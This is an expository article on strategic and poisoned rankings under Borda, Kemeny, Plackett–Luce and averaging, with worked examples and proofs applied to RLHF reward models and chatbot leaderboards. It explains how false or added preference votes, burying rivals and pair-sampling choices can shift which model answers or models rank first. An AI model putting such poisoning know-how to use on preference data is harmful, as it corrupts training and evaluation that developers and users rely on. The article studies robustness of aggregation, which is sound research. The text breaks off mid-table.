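# Strategic and poisoned rankings under Borda, Kemeny, Plackett–Luce and averaging

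## Four ways to combine rankings, and who might falsify them

Rank aggregation means combining many people's rankings of the same things into one ranking. Hiring committees do it, and so do sportswriters in weekly polls of college teams. Companies that build chatbots now do it on a far larger scale when they train language models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Public websites use similar votes to rank the models themselves. In voting theory, the things being ranked are called *alternatives*, and the full collection of submitted rankings is a *profile*.

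Anyone who knows the rule for combining rankings may gain by submitting a false ranking, and an outsider with access to the data may do more damage. How far the result moves depends partly on the rule. Four rules come up often in practice and research: Borda, Kemeny, Plackett–Luce and plain averaging.

### The four rules

In 1770 Jean-Charles de Borda read a paper on voting to the French Academy of Sciences. Under the Borda rule, each ranking gives an alternative one point for every alternative below it. With $m$ alternatives, a first place earns $m-1$ points and a last place nothing. Over $n$ voters, the score of alternative $x$ is

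$$B(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\#\{y : x \succ_i y\},$$

where $x \succ_i y$ means that voter $i$ puts $x$ above $y$. The totals fix the order. Borda wanted to reward broad support, and Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, gives an example with 21 voters. Their first choices split 8, 7 and 6. The option with only 6 first places wins on points, 26 to 21 to 16, because all but one of the other voters have it second.

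John Kemeny, in 1959, treated rankings as data points and looked for the one in the middle. That takes a measure of distance. The *Kendall tau distance* $d(R,R')$ is the number of pairs of alternatives that two rankings put in opposite order, so swapping two neighbours costs 1 and turning a whole ranking upside down costs $m(m-1)/2$. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the smallest total distance to the submitted rankings $R_1,\dots,R_n$:

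$$R^{*}=\arg\min_{R}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(R,R_i).$$

If one alternative beats every other in head-to-head majority comparisons (a *Condorcet winner*), the Kemeny ranking must put it first. If it were ranked lower, swapping it with the alternative directly above would bring the ranking closer to those of a majority of voters.

The Plackett–Luce model gives each alternative a positive strength $\lambda$ and treats a ranking as a series of choices: a first place out of everything, then a second place out of what is left, and so on, each time with probability proportional to strength. The ranking $x_1 \succ x_2 \succ \dots \succ x_m$ then has probability

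$$P(x_1 \succ \dots \succ x_m)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\lambda_{x_j}}{\lambda_{x_j}+\lambda_{x_{j+1}}+\dots+\lambda_{x_m}}.$$

If A, B and C have strengths 3, 2 and 1, the Plackett–Luce probability of the ranking A, B, C is 3/6 × 2/3 × 1, or one third. To combine a profile of rankings, one finds the strengths that make the profile most probable and sorts the alternatives by strength. With only two alternatives, the probability that $a$ ranks above $b$ is $\lambda_a/(\lambda_a+\lambda_b)$, and the model is called Bradley–Terry.

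Averaging works on numbers instead of orderings. Each person rates each alternative, say from 0 to 10, and the means fix the order.

The rules can disagree even when everybody is honest. The Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's rival at the Academy, made up an election to show it:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | Peter, Paul, Jack |
| 1 | Peter, Jack, Paul |
| 29 | Paul, Peter, Jack |
| 10 | Paul, Jack, Peter |
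| 10 | Jack, Peter, Paul |
| 1 | Jack, Paul, Peter |

Peter beats Paul by 41 votes to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, so the Kemeny ranking is Peter, Paul, Jack, with a total distance of 73, compared with 74 for Paul, Peter, Jack. Borda ranks Paul first, with 109 points to Peter's 101. The Plackett–Luce fit gives the same order as Borda here, with most probable strengths, scaled to sum to 1, of about 0.478 for Paul, 0.417 for Peter and 0.105 for Jack. Averaging needs ratings, which these ballots lack, but the mean of rank positions always gives the Borda order (here 1.65 for Paul and 1.75 for Peter).

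### What the rules estimate

Condorcet thought Paul's victory absurd, but whether it is depends on what the vote is for. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) distinguishes two views of voting. In the first, people want different things and voting finds a compromise. In the second, some alternatives really are better, and each vote is noisy evidence of which ones.

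The Kemeny rule fits the second view under a noise model that Condorcet proposed. Suppose a correct ranking exists, and each voter independently gets each pair right with the same probability $p>1/2$. If a ranking $R$ agrees with $s(R)$ of the $M$ pairwise votes in the profile, the probability of seeing that profile when $R$ is correct is proportional to $p^{s(R)}(1-p)^{M-s(R)}$. For any such $p$, this probability increases with agreement, and the ranking with the most agreement has the smallest total Kendall tau distance. Young gives an example with 60 voters in which a majority prefers *a* to *b* (33 to 27), *b* to *c* (42 to 18) and *c* to *a* (35 to 25), so no ranking can agree with all three majorities. The order *b, c, a* agrees with 104 pairwise votes and *a, b, c* with 100. If voters are right 60 percent of the time, the first is about five times as probable as the second.

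Borda has its own justifications when only the winner matters. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, noted that it sometimes gives a better estimate of the single best alternative, and *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) finds that this happens at high noise, when voters do little better than guess. One can also choose a noise model to fit Borda. Conitzer and Sandholm make the probability of a vote proportional to 2 raised to the number of points it gives the true winner. Multiplying these probabilities across voters adds the exponents to give the Borda score, so the top scorer is the most likely winner.

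Plackett–Luce drops Condorcet's assumption that every pair is equally easy to judge. In a *random utility model*, each alternative has a true value, and each person perceives that value plus some random noise and ranks the alternatives accordingly. People therefore confuse two alternatives more often when their values are close. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), this gives exactly the Plackett–Luce formula, and fitting it recovers the strengths. Gumbel noise is a convenient assumption, but *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2012) found that normally distributed noise fitted better on both of its datasets, a public election and people's rankings of sushi. Averaging has the simplest justification, which is that the mean approaches the true quality if everyone uses the scale the same way and errors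 cancel.

All of these arguments depend on voters' errors being honest. Conitzer and Sandholm's results require votes to be independent given the truth. A person who ranks a strong rival last because of how others will probably vote violates this condition, so a proof that a rule is the best estimator does not show how it behaves when voters lie.

### Where the rules occur

Sports polls mostly use Borda or something close to it. The Associated Press poll of American college football gives 25 points for a first-place vote, 24 for second, and so on down to 1. Committees use various rules, often points or averaged scores.

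Language models are the newer case. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: start from a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a *reward model* to them, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model. The reward model is a function $r$ that assigns a score to any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Annotators usually compare two answers, and the fit minimises

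$$-\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big),$$

where $y^{+}$ is the answer the annotator preferred, $y^{-}$ the other one, and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. This is the Bradley–Terry likelihood with $\lambda=e^{r}$. Even where annotators rank a longer list, developers often break the list up into pairs, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. With ample data and a flexible enough reward model, the fitted scores put the answers to a prompt in Borda order.

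Training can amplify small errors in the scores. In the idealised version of the last step, the trained model gives answer $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$, where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this training, $r(x,y)$ is the answer's score, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. At $\beta=10$, a false report that raises only one answer's score by 0.1 multiplies that answer's probability relative to any other by about 2.7.

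Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but it still uses a voting rule. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), DPO inherits the aggregation problem because it replaces the explicit reward with an implicit one, still without a theory of whose preferences count.

Developers can combine rankings without deliberately choosing a rule, and mostly they do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, found that technical reports often leave the reasons for such design choices partial, implicit or unstated. *Differential Voting* (2026) makes the same criticism about the Bradley–Terry family. Yet routine steps can change the rule. Halpern and colleagues point out that reducing each comparison to its majority verdict before fitting Bradley–Terry produces Copeland's rule, which ranks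 alternatives by the number of majority contests they win. In a rare exception to the silence about the choice of rule, *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compared five models on 15,000 rankings and reported results under Kemeny, Borda, Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce. Kemeny, Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce put the five in the same order, which is reassuring for honest data with clear gaps between the models but is not evidence about falsified data.

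Chatbot leaderboards are just as uniform. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor then clicks one of four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad) before the names appear. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. The reasons given in its *FAQ*, which do not include resistance to false votes, are that the method is well proven for paired comparisons, quick to compute and easy to extend, for instance to correct for an answer's style.

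Researchers have mostly judged the choice on other grounds. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a comparison of rating systems on how well they predicted withheld votes, how much they depended on user settings and whether their rankings were logically consistent. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, tended to give the most consistent results, especially when some models had far more comparisons than others. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested the Bradley–Terry assumption on 1.8 million Arena votes. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the fitted scores implied, though correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard order.

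### Who falsifies, and with what power

Three sorts of falsifier appear in the research, and results about one often fail to carry over to another.

| | Aim | Knowledge | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic annotator | A result closer to their own real preferences | The rule, and some idea of what others will report | Their own report only |
| Coalition | A result that all its members prefer | The same, plus one another's plans | One report per member |
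| Data poisoner | A chosen result, whatever anyone prefers | Anything from the data format to the full dataset | Added reports, altered labels or deleted reports |

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give a simple example of a strategic annotator in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Three people rate an answer from 0 to 10, and the system takes the mean. Two of them give it a 6. The third thinks it deserves a 3, which would make the mean 5, but reports 0 to bring the mean down to 4, closer to 3. The lie would not have changed the median, which is 6 either way. To lie effectively, the third person has to guess roughly what the others will say. Annotators who know less about the others' ratings might be less tempted to lie, but Conitzer and colleagues doubt that a system can rely on keeping them uninformed.

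Whether a vote counts as a lie also depends on what the annotator was asked to do. Coyne distinguishes annotators who stand in for the designers' judgement from annotators who represent the public. Someone who votes for a personal favourite against the company's guidelines is misreporting if they stand in for the designers, but doing their job if they represent the public.

Plenty of bad data comes from people who aren't trying to manipulate the result. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotations record opinions that people make up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. This shows how much the outcome can depend on which reports are kept, and a poisoner able to delete reports could choose them more carefully.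 *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) studies such deletions in Arena-style data, where a few can be enough to change the top rankings.

Adding reports is easier for an outsider. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that Arena lets people vote as often as they like and that the data researchers receive don't identify voters, so a hundred votes from one person can look like votes from a hundred people. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model can enter the leaderboard with as few as 1,000 votes, though it usually needs more. Employers of professional annotators can use contracts and test questions with known answers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) considers both infeasible for anonymous users, and instead proposes showing each user one answer from a stronger model and one from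 a weaker model to see which they prefer. Altering labels requires access to the dataset between collection and training.

The table does not cover manipulation by adding alternatives to the ballot. Young calls Borda highly susceptible to manipulative practices, but in the example behind that remark every voter is honest, and strategists reverse the Borda order of the three serious alternatives by adding three weak ones.

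### Four meanings of "vulnerable"

Calling a rule vulnerable can mean that someone does better by misreporting in at least one profile, however rare. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, this is true of nearly every reasonable voting rule, so this definition alone does little to distinguish between them.

It can also mean that a liar can work out which false ranking helps, which is a hard computation for some rules. Even finding the Kemeny winner from honest rankings is hard in the worst case once there are many alternatives. It can mean that lies often succeed in realistic profiles, which depends on people's actual preferences. Finally, it can mean that a small share of false reports changes the result a lot.

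A poisoner can need far fewer ballots than strategic voters to change the winner. In Condorcet's 81 ballots, Peter leads Paul by 41 to 40, and the Kemeny rule puts Peter first. A poisoner can put Paul first by switching Peter and Paul on one ballot that ranks Peter higher. Paul's supporters already rank him above Peter, so they can help him only by *burying* Peter, which means ranking a strong rival falsely low, in this case below Jack. It takes 21 of them doing this together to put Paul clearly in first place.

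## What false rankings do to each rule on a small example

Seven voters rank three alternatives, A, B and C. Four prefer A to B to C, and the other three prefer B to A to C. If everyone votes honestly, A comes first under all four rules. The three who prefer B want to change that, and the obvious way to try is to bury A by falsely reporting B, C, A.

For averaging, suppose each voter's honest ratings are 10 for their favourite, 8 for their second choice and 0 for their last choice. A liar lowers A's rating from 8 to 0 and changes nothing else. The table shows the results for zero to three liars.

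| Liars | Borda points (A, B, C) | Total Kendall tau distance: A, B, C / B, A, C | Plackett–Luce strengths (A, B, C) | Mean ratings (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11, 10, 0 | 3 / 4 | 0.571, 0.429, 0 | 9.14, 8.86 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 1 | 4 / 5 | 0.469, 0.482, 0.049 | 8.00, 8.86 |
| 2 | 9, 10, 2 | 5 / 6 | 0.377, 0.522, 0.102 | 6.86, 8.86 |
| 3 | 8, 10, 3 | 6 / 7 | 0.292, 0.554, 0.155 | 5.71, 8.86 |

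One lie puts B first under Plackett–Luce and averaging. Under Borda, one lie produces a tie and two put B first. Under Kemeny, A stays first even if all three lie.

This profile is designed to make the rules give different results, and it proves no general order among them. The results depend heavily on A leading B by a single vote. With a split of five to two, both of B's supporters could bury A and Borda would still put A first, by 10 points to 9. Plackett–Luce would also put A first, with strengths of 0.478 for A and 0.422 for B, but averaging would still fail after one false ranking.

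### Borda and Kemeny

B's supporters already give B the most points a ballot can give, so they can't help B directly. They can take a point from A only by giving it to C, which changes the ballot from B, A, C to B, C, A and widens B's lead over A on that ballot from one point to two. The size of the lead depends on where the ballot places C, even though in every voter's real opinion C has nothing to do with the contest between A and B.

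The lie has more effect when there are more alternatives. With $m$ alternatives, an honest voter who ranks A directly below B gives B one more point than A, while a voter who ranks B first and buries A in last place gives B $m-1$ more. Each lie removes $m-2$ points from A's lead over B. Suppose we add D, a near-copy of C that every honest voter ranks just below C. A now leads B by 18 points to 17. A single false report of B, C, D, A cuts A's score to 16, and B wins. Conitzer and colleagues warn that Borda performs badly with near-copies in general, and that near-copies may be common among a chatbot's answers to the same prompt.

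Burying A also gives C the points that A loses. If A's four supporters responded by burying B, ranking the candidates A, C, B, the totals would be 8 for A, 7 for C and 6 for B. C would finish second, one point behind A, although it is every voter's true last choice.

Kemeny counts votes pair by pair. B's supporters already rank B above A, so a false ballot can't add to B's votes against A. Burying changes only the contest between A and C, from 7–0 to 4–3. A still beats both rivals, so it remains the Condorcet winner and stays first. In the table, each lie adds 1 to both distances, so the gap between them doesn't change.

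Burying would work under Kemeny only if the liars made C beat A, creating a cycle of majorities. They can't do that here because four of the seven voters rank A first, but in other profiles a voter can gain by lying under Kemeny.

A data poisoner can still make B win under Kemeny by switching A and B on one ballot, as in Condorcet's election. A poisoner who can only add ballots needs two. Under Borda, one added ballot is enough if it ranks B first, C second and A third.

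### One ballot in the Plackett–Luce likelihood

Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the strengths, scaled to sum to 1. A ballot B, A, C has probability $b\times\frac{a}{a+c}$, and the false ballot B, C, A has probability $b\times\frac{c}{a+c}$. The ballots differ only in whether A or C is chosen second.

In the honest profile every ballot ranks C last, so the likelihood keeps rising as $c$ shrinks towards zero, and the fit has no finite solution on the log scale. Azari Soufiani and colleagues give Ford's condition for a finite solution, which is that for any split of the alternatives into two groups, each group must have a member that some ballot ranks above a member of the other. The split between C and the other two fails this condition. In the limit, A and B are each certain to beat C, so second places carry no information and first places alone determine the strengths, which are 4/7 for A and 3/7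 for B.

Now one voter lies, and C has beaten A once. With $c=0$ that event would be impossible, so the fit has to give C some strength. The probability of the seven ballots is

$$\frac{a^{6}\,b^{7}\,c}{(b+c)^{4}(a+c)^{3}}.$$

Setting the derivatives of its logarithm to zero gives three equations:

$$6=7a+\frac{3a}{a+c},\qquad 7=7b+\frac{4b}{b+c},\qquad 1=7c+\frac{4c}{b+c}+\frac{3c}{a+c}.$$

The left side of each equation is the number of choices an alternative won, and the right side is the number expected under the model. A won four first places and two of its three contests with C for second. B won three first places and all four of its contests with C. The solution is about 0.469 for A, 0.482 for B and 0.049 for C. It is the only maximum because the log-likelihood is concave.

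One can see that B must lead without solving anything. Subtracting the equation for A from the equation for B leaves

$$1=7(b-a)+\frac{4b}{b+c}-\frac{3a}{a+c}.$$

If A were at least as strong as B, the first term would be zero or negative. The fraction $b/(b+c)$ would be no larger than $a/(a+c)$, so the other two terms would sum to at most $b/(b+c)$, which is less than 1. The equation would then have no solution.

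The lie works because the model fits a single number to all of A's placements, so losing second place to C once also lowers A's predicted share of first places. A still has four of the seven first places, or 57 percent, but the fitted model predicts only 47 percent.

The effect of that loss also depends on how unlikely it was under the model. If the model gives a choice probability $p$, that choice pulls the log-strength of the chosen alternative upwards with force $1-p$, so an unlikely choice pulls much harder than a likely one. The six honest voters all put C last, but the model already gave that a high probability, so their ballots pull back only weakly. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) similarly finds that, in general, Plackett–Luce and Bradley–Terry predictions are most sensitive when some of the probabilities involved are close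 to 0 or 1.

That paper also proves that models of longer rankings are more robust than Bradley–Terry. In the seven-voter example, Bradley–Terry is the more robust of the two. After one lie, the fit to full rankings puts B first, while a Bradley–Terry fit to the same ballots, broken into pairs, gives a tie. These results don't conflict, because the theorem is about how sharply one predicted probability responds to small changes in others, while the example is about how many false ballots it takes to change the winner.

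Ballots about C change the Plackett–Luce estimates for A and B here, even though the model is known for ignoring irrelevant alternatives. *Preselection Bandits* (2019) notes that it is the only model to satisfy Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever else is on offer. The axiom applies once the strengths are fixed, but here they have to be estimated from the ballots.

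### Why Bradley–Terry gives the Borda order

Reward-model developers often break rankings into pairs, which turns each of the seven ballots here into three comparisons. With one liar, A beats B by 4 to 3 and C by 6 to 1, and B beats C by 7 to 0. The Bradley–Terry fit makes A and B equal, each 13 times as strong as C. Borda also ties them, at 10 points each.

The match follows from the likelihood equations. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of times $i$ beat $j$, let $n_{ij}=w_{ij}+w_{ji}$ be the number of times anyone compared them, and let $r_i$ be the score of $i$, the logarithm of its strength. The log-likelihood is the sum from reward-model training without its minus sign:

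$$\ell=\sum_{i\neq j}w_{ij}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

Its derivative with respect to $r_i$ is $\sum_{j\ne i}\big(w_{ij}-n_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)\big)$. At the maximum this is zero, so

$$W_i=\sum_{j\neq i}w_{ij}=\sum_{j\neq i}n_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

Again, actual wins equal expected wins. Now suppose every pair has the same number of comparisons, $n$. Add $n/2$ to both sides, as if $i$ had also played itself $n$ times and won half. Since $\sigma(0)=1/2$, the equation becomes

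$$W_i+\frac n2=n\,f(r_i),\qquad f(t)=\sum_{j}\sigma(t-r_j),$$

where the sum now runs over every alternative, including $i$. The function $f$ is the same for all of them, and it increases with $t$. An alternative with more wins therefore has a higher score, and the other way round. When every voter ranks everything, the wins of $i$ are the alternatives below it, added up over the ballots. That is its Borda score.

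People have found this result several times. Halpern and colleagues trace the wins equation to Zermelo, whose original work was about chess, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* gives the version familiar in sport, that Bradley–Terry reproduces the order of won–lost records when the schedule is balanced. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a version for RLHF with unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random. They also noted that annotators may have a reason to misreport, since Borda rewards some lies.

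Their version adds a small penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i r_i^2$, which keeps the scores finite even when an alternative never wins. The penalty adds $\lambda r_i$ to the expected-wins side of the equation. That term also increases with $r_i$, so the order is still Borda's.

Bradley–Terry can therefore overrule a majority. With two liars, it puts B first even though four of the seven voters still report A above B. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) shows more generally that random utility models fitted by maximum likelihood do not always follow the majority opinion.

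Once the number of comparisons for each pair is fixed, the fit depends only on win totals. Suppose A once beat B, B once beat C and C once beat A. Reversing all three results leaves every win total, and so every estimated strength, unchanged. With a balanced schedule, a loss to C lowers A's strength exactly as much as a loss to B. Someone who wants B to win but never gets to compare A with B can therefore still hurt A by voting for C over A. A's supporters can likewise hurt B by voting for C over B. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) test this tactic on votes from a chatbot leaderboard.

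### What unequal sampling changes

The proof needs equal numbers of comparisons. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) give a similar derivation in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* and warn that the result may fail when the numbers are unequal. In the seven-voter example with two liars, A beats B in 4 comparisons out of 7 and C in 5 out of 7, and B always beats C. With 7 comparisons for each pair, A has 9 wins and B has 10, so B comes first.

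Suppose voters are now asked about A and B three times as often, the other pairs are left alone, and every voter answers as before. A has 12 wins over B and 5 over C, for a total of 17. B has 9 over A and 7 over C, for a total of 16. A and B have faced C equally often, so the one with more wins gets the higher score, and A comes first. The lie no longer works because it acts through C, and comparisons with C now make up a smaller share of the data.

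Halpern and colleagues state the result for comparisons in which the two answers are drawn independently and some answers are likelier to be drawn than others. Bradley–Terry then ranks answers by their chance of beating a randomly drawn opponent, which is a Borda score that gives more weight to common opponents. In the example, C is drawn a third as often as A or B, so A leads. B would overtake A if C were drawn more than half as often as either of them.

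Bradley–Terry handles some kinds of imbalance well. If the organisers compare B with C 70 times instead of 7 in the honest profile, B wins 73 of 77 comparisons, or 95 percent, and A wins 11 of 14, or 79 percent. Sorting by win rate would put B first. Bradley–Terry still makes A stronger, by 4 to 3, because C loses every comparison and beating it doesn't raise B's strength relative to A's. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) gives this reason for preferring the model to average win rates on Chatbot Arena, but adds that the model assumes an unbiased process for sampling comparisons.

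If some set of strengths matches the preferences exactly, any sampling plan that links all the alternatives will recover it with enough data. If no set matches, the ranking can depend on the rule and on which pairs are shown. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) proves that the Borda and Bradley–Terry orders agree if the model is true, but that with many alternatives a small departure from the model can make them disagree about the order of two alternatives. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), different ways of choosing pairs can lead to different rankings even with unlimited votes and unchanged preferences. False reports can produce data that no strengths match. In the example, the two liars make A narrowly beat B but do much worse than B against C.

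The usual correction is to weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that its pair is sampled, which *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* does to avoid overweighting commonly sampled pairs. In the example, each vote between A and B then counts as a third of a vote, the totals return to 9 and 10, and B is first again. The correction removes the effect of uneven sampling, but by restoring the Borda order it also restores the advantage the two liars gained by burying A.

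### Averages and medians

Under averaging, one voter can put B first without changing C's rating. Dropping A from 8 to 0 lowers its mean by 8/7, or 1.14 points, and the honest gap between A and B is only 0.29. Any rating of A below 6 is enough to put B first. In general, changing one rating out of $n$ moves the mean by the size of the change divided by $n$, so one voter can move it by at most the width of the scale divided by $n$.

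The further a voter's honest rating is from the end of the scale, the more a false rating can move the mean. Suppose everyone had rated their second choice 1 instead of 8. The honest means would be 6.14 for A and 4.86 for B. If all three of B's supporters then rated A at 0, A's mean would fall only to 5.71, and A would still win. The voters' honest rankings are the same in both versions, which differ only in how strongly voters prefer their first choice.

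Borda is also an average, but of numbers that the voter doesn't choose. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an alternative's Borda count is the average, over people, of its percentile in each person's ordering. A voter who barely prefers B to A gives them the same points as one who loves B and hates A. A Borda voter can widen the gap only by ranking another alternative between A and B, so with only two alternatives nobody can gain by lying, as they can under averaging.

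The same arithmetic applies when there is only one thing to rate and each person wants the mean to land near their own opinion. Call that opinion $t$, and let $\bar y$ be the mean of the other $n-1$ ratings. The report that brings the overall mean exactly to $t$ is

$$x=t+(n-1)(t-\bar y).$$

A rater therefore has to multiply any disagreement with the others by $n-1$. In the example from Conitzer and colleagues, with honest opinions of 6, 6 and 3, the formula gives the third person $3+2\times(3-6)=-3$. The scale stops at 0, so the third person does best by reporting 0. With 100 raters, someone who wants a 5 when the others average 5.5 would need to report −44.5. In a large group, almost everyone who disagrees with the mean does best by reporting one end of the scale.

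The other raters can exaggerate in response. If the two who think the answer deserves a 6 both report 9, the ratings are 0, 9 and 9, and their mean is 6. Nobody can then gain by changing their report, because those two have the result they want and the third person can't go below 0. But all three ratings are false, so anyone who later uses them as a record of opinion will be badly misled.

Taking the median removes the reason to exaggerate if preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each person has a best value for the result and likes the result less the further it moves from that value in either direction. Suppose a person's best value is below the median. Reporting a different value below the median leaves the median unchanged, and reporting one above it can only push the median up, further from what the person wants. The same argument works in reverse for someone whose best value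 is above the median, and someone whose best value is the median has nothing to gain. The median is therefore *strategyproof* under this condition, which means that no one can gain by misreporting. Conitzer and colleagues credit this finding to Moulin (1980).

Sorting by medians also keeps A above B in the seven-voter example, despite the three liars. Four voters rate A at 10 and B at 8, so those are the medians whatever the other three report.

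That protection doesn't extend to every contest, because someone who wants B to win isn't trying to bring A's rating close to their honest opinion of A. Suppose three people rate two alternatives as follows.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Rater 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Rater 3 | 9 | 6 |

The medians are 7 for A and 6 for B, so A wins. Rater 2 prefers B and lowers A's score from 7 to 0. A's median falls to 5, and B wins. Rater 2 thinks A deserves a 7 but wants A's median to be as low as possible, and Moulin's result does not cover that kind of preference.

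## Impossibility theorems for honest ranking

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that no reasonable rule for picking one winner can remove every reason to lie. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that pick a winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three alternatives can win, and no voter is a dictator whose favourite always wins, then in some profile some voter can get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking. Borda, Kemeny and Plackett–Luce all meet these conditions once a fixed order settles ties.

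The core of one proof needs only two voters. Suppose that neither can ever gain by lying and that every alternative can win. Each ballot the first voter might submit leaves a set of alternatives that the second can make win. The second must always get their favourite from that set, or they would gain by lying. The first voter's favourite, X, must be in the set, because otherwise the first voter could gain by switching to a ballot that makes X win. Suppose the set also contains Y but not Z. The set can be shown to depend only on X, so we can choose the first voter's other preferences freely. Let the first voter prefer Z to Y, and let the second rank Z first and Y second. Y wins, because Z is not in the set. But if the first voter copied the second's ballot, Z would be first on both and would win, so the first voter gains by lying. The set must therefore contain either X alone or every alternative.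 A similar argument shows that the same one of these two cases holds whatever the first voter submits, so one of the voters is a dictator.

Gibbard's own theorem is wider, covering any procedure without chance in which people choose from a list of possible reports, including ratings. If there are three or more possible outcomes and no dictator, at least one person has no report that is best whatever the others do. Under averaging, for example, a voter who likes A best, B second and C least does best to rate B 0 out of 10 if the close contest is between A and B, but 10 if it is between B and C.

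Organisers can avoid these impossibility results by drawing one ballot at random and adopting its ranking. A ballot then matters only if it is drawn, so voters do best by ranking honestly. But the result ignores every other ballot.

### Comparing whole rankings

A leaderboard shows a whole ranking, not just a winner, so we must first specify which of two rankings a voter would prefer. Someone whose true ranking is A, B, C presumably likes that result best, but their ballot doesn't show whether they would prefer B, A, C or A, C, B. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem can be applied by treating every possible ranking as an alternative, but it assumes that voters might have any preferences over those rankings. Voters who want the result to resemble their own ranking have a much narrower range of preferences. The median rating is strategyproof for a similarly narrow range, so there was some hope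 of finding a strategyproof ranking method too.

Bossert and Sprumont (2014), in *Strategy-proof preference aggregation*, use a cautious definition of strategyproofness based on *betweenness*. A result $T'$ lies between a voter's true ranking $R$ and another result $T$ if $T'$ keeps every pair on which $R$ and $T$ agree. Moving from $T$ to a different $T'$ therefore corrects some pairs, from this voter's point of view, and spoils none. A rule is strategyproof in this sense if no voter can misreport their ranking and get a different result that lies between the honest result and their true ranking.

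Kemeny passes this test for any number of alternatives. To see why, let $T$ be the honest result, $L$ the false ballot and $T'$ the result after the lie. Write $d$ for Kendall tau distance and $D$ for the total distance to everyone else's ballots. If $T'$ lies between $R$ and $T$, then

$$d(T,T')=d(R,T)-d(R,T')\le D(T')-D(T)\le d(L,T)-d(L,T')\le d(T,T').$$

The first inequality holds because $T$ minimises total distance when the voter reports $R$, and the second because $T'$ does so when the voter reports $L$. The last is the triangle inequality. The two ends are equal, so all the terms are equal, and $T$ and $T'$ tie whether or not the voter lies. A fixed tie-breaking rule picks the same one both times, so the lie does not change the outcome.

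Betweenness leaves many pairs of results uncompared, so a lie that corrects two pairs and spoils one doesn't count as a gain. Under a stricter test based on Kendall tau distance, a voter prefers whichever result reverses fewer of their pairs. Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers (2025), in *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff*, show that Kemeny passes this test with three alternatives, given a suitable tie-break. Two chains of neighbour swaps lead from A, B, C to its reverse: one through B, A, C and B, C, A, the other through A, C, B and C, A, B. If the tie-break order has A, B, C first, it must not put the reverse ahead of both intermediate rankings on either chain. With four or more alternatives and at least five voters, Kemeny fails under any such tie-break.

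Kendall tau distance does not always reflect what people want. Athanasoglou and colleagues adapt an example from Nishimura and Ok in which a professor ranks three job candidates A, B, C, and the department will hire the highest available candidate in its joint ranking. The joint rankings B, A, C and A, C, B each reverse one pair in the professor's ranking, so they are equally distant from that ranking. Yet A, C, B gives the professor a better hire if all three candidates are available or if only A and B are, and a worse one only when the choice is between B and C. Counting pairs equally suits people who care about the whole order, but it is a poor fit for a company that mainly wants its own model to come first. Annotators who care about how a trained language model behaves need another definition of a better outcome.

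### A profitable lie under Kemeny

*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Eberl and Lederer, 2026) gives an example with five voters and four alternatives. The table shows the distance from each honest ballot to two possible results.

| Voter | True ranking | Distance to D, A, B, C | Distance to C, D, A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | C, D, A, B | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | D, B, A, C | 1 | 4 |
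| 4 | B, C, D, A | 4 | 3 |
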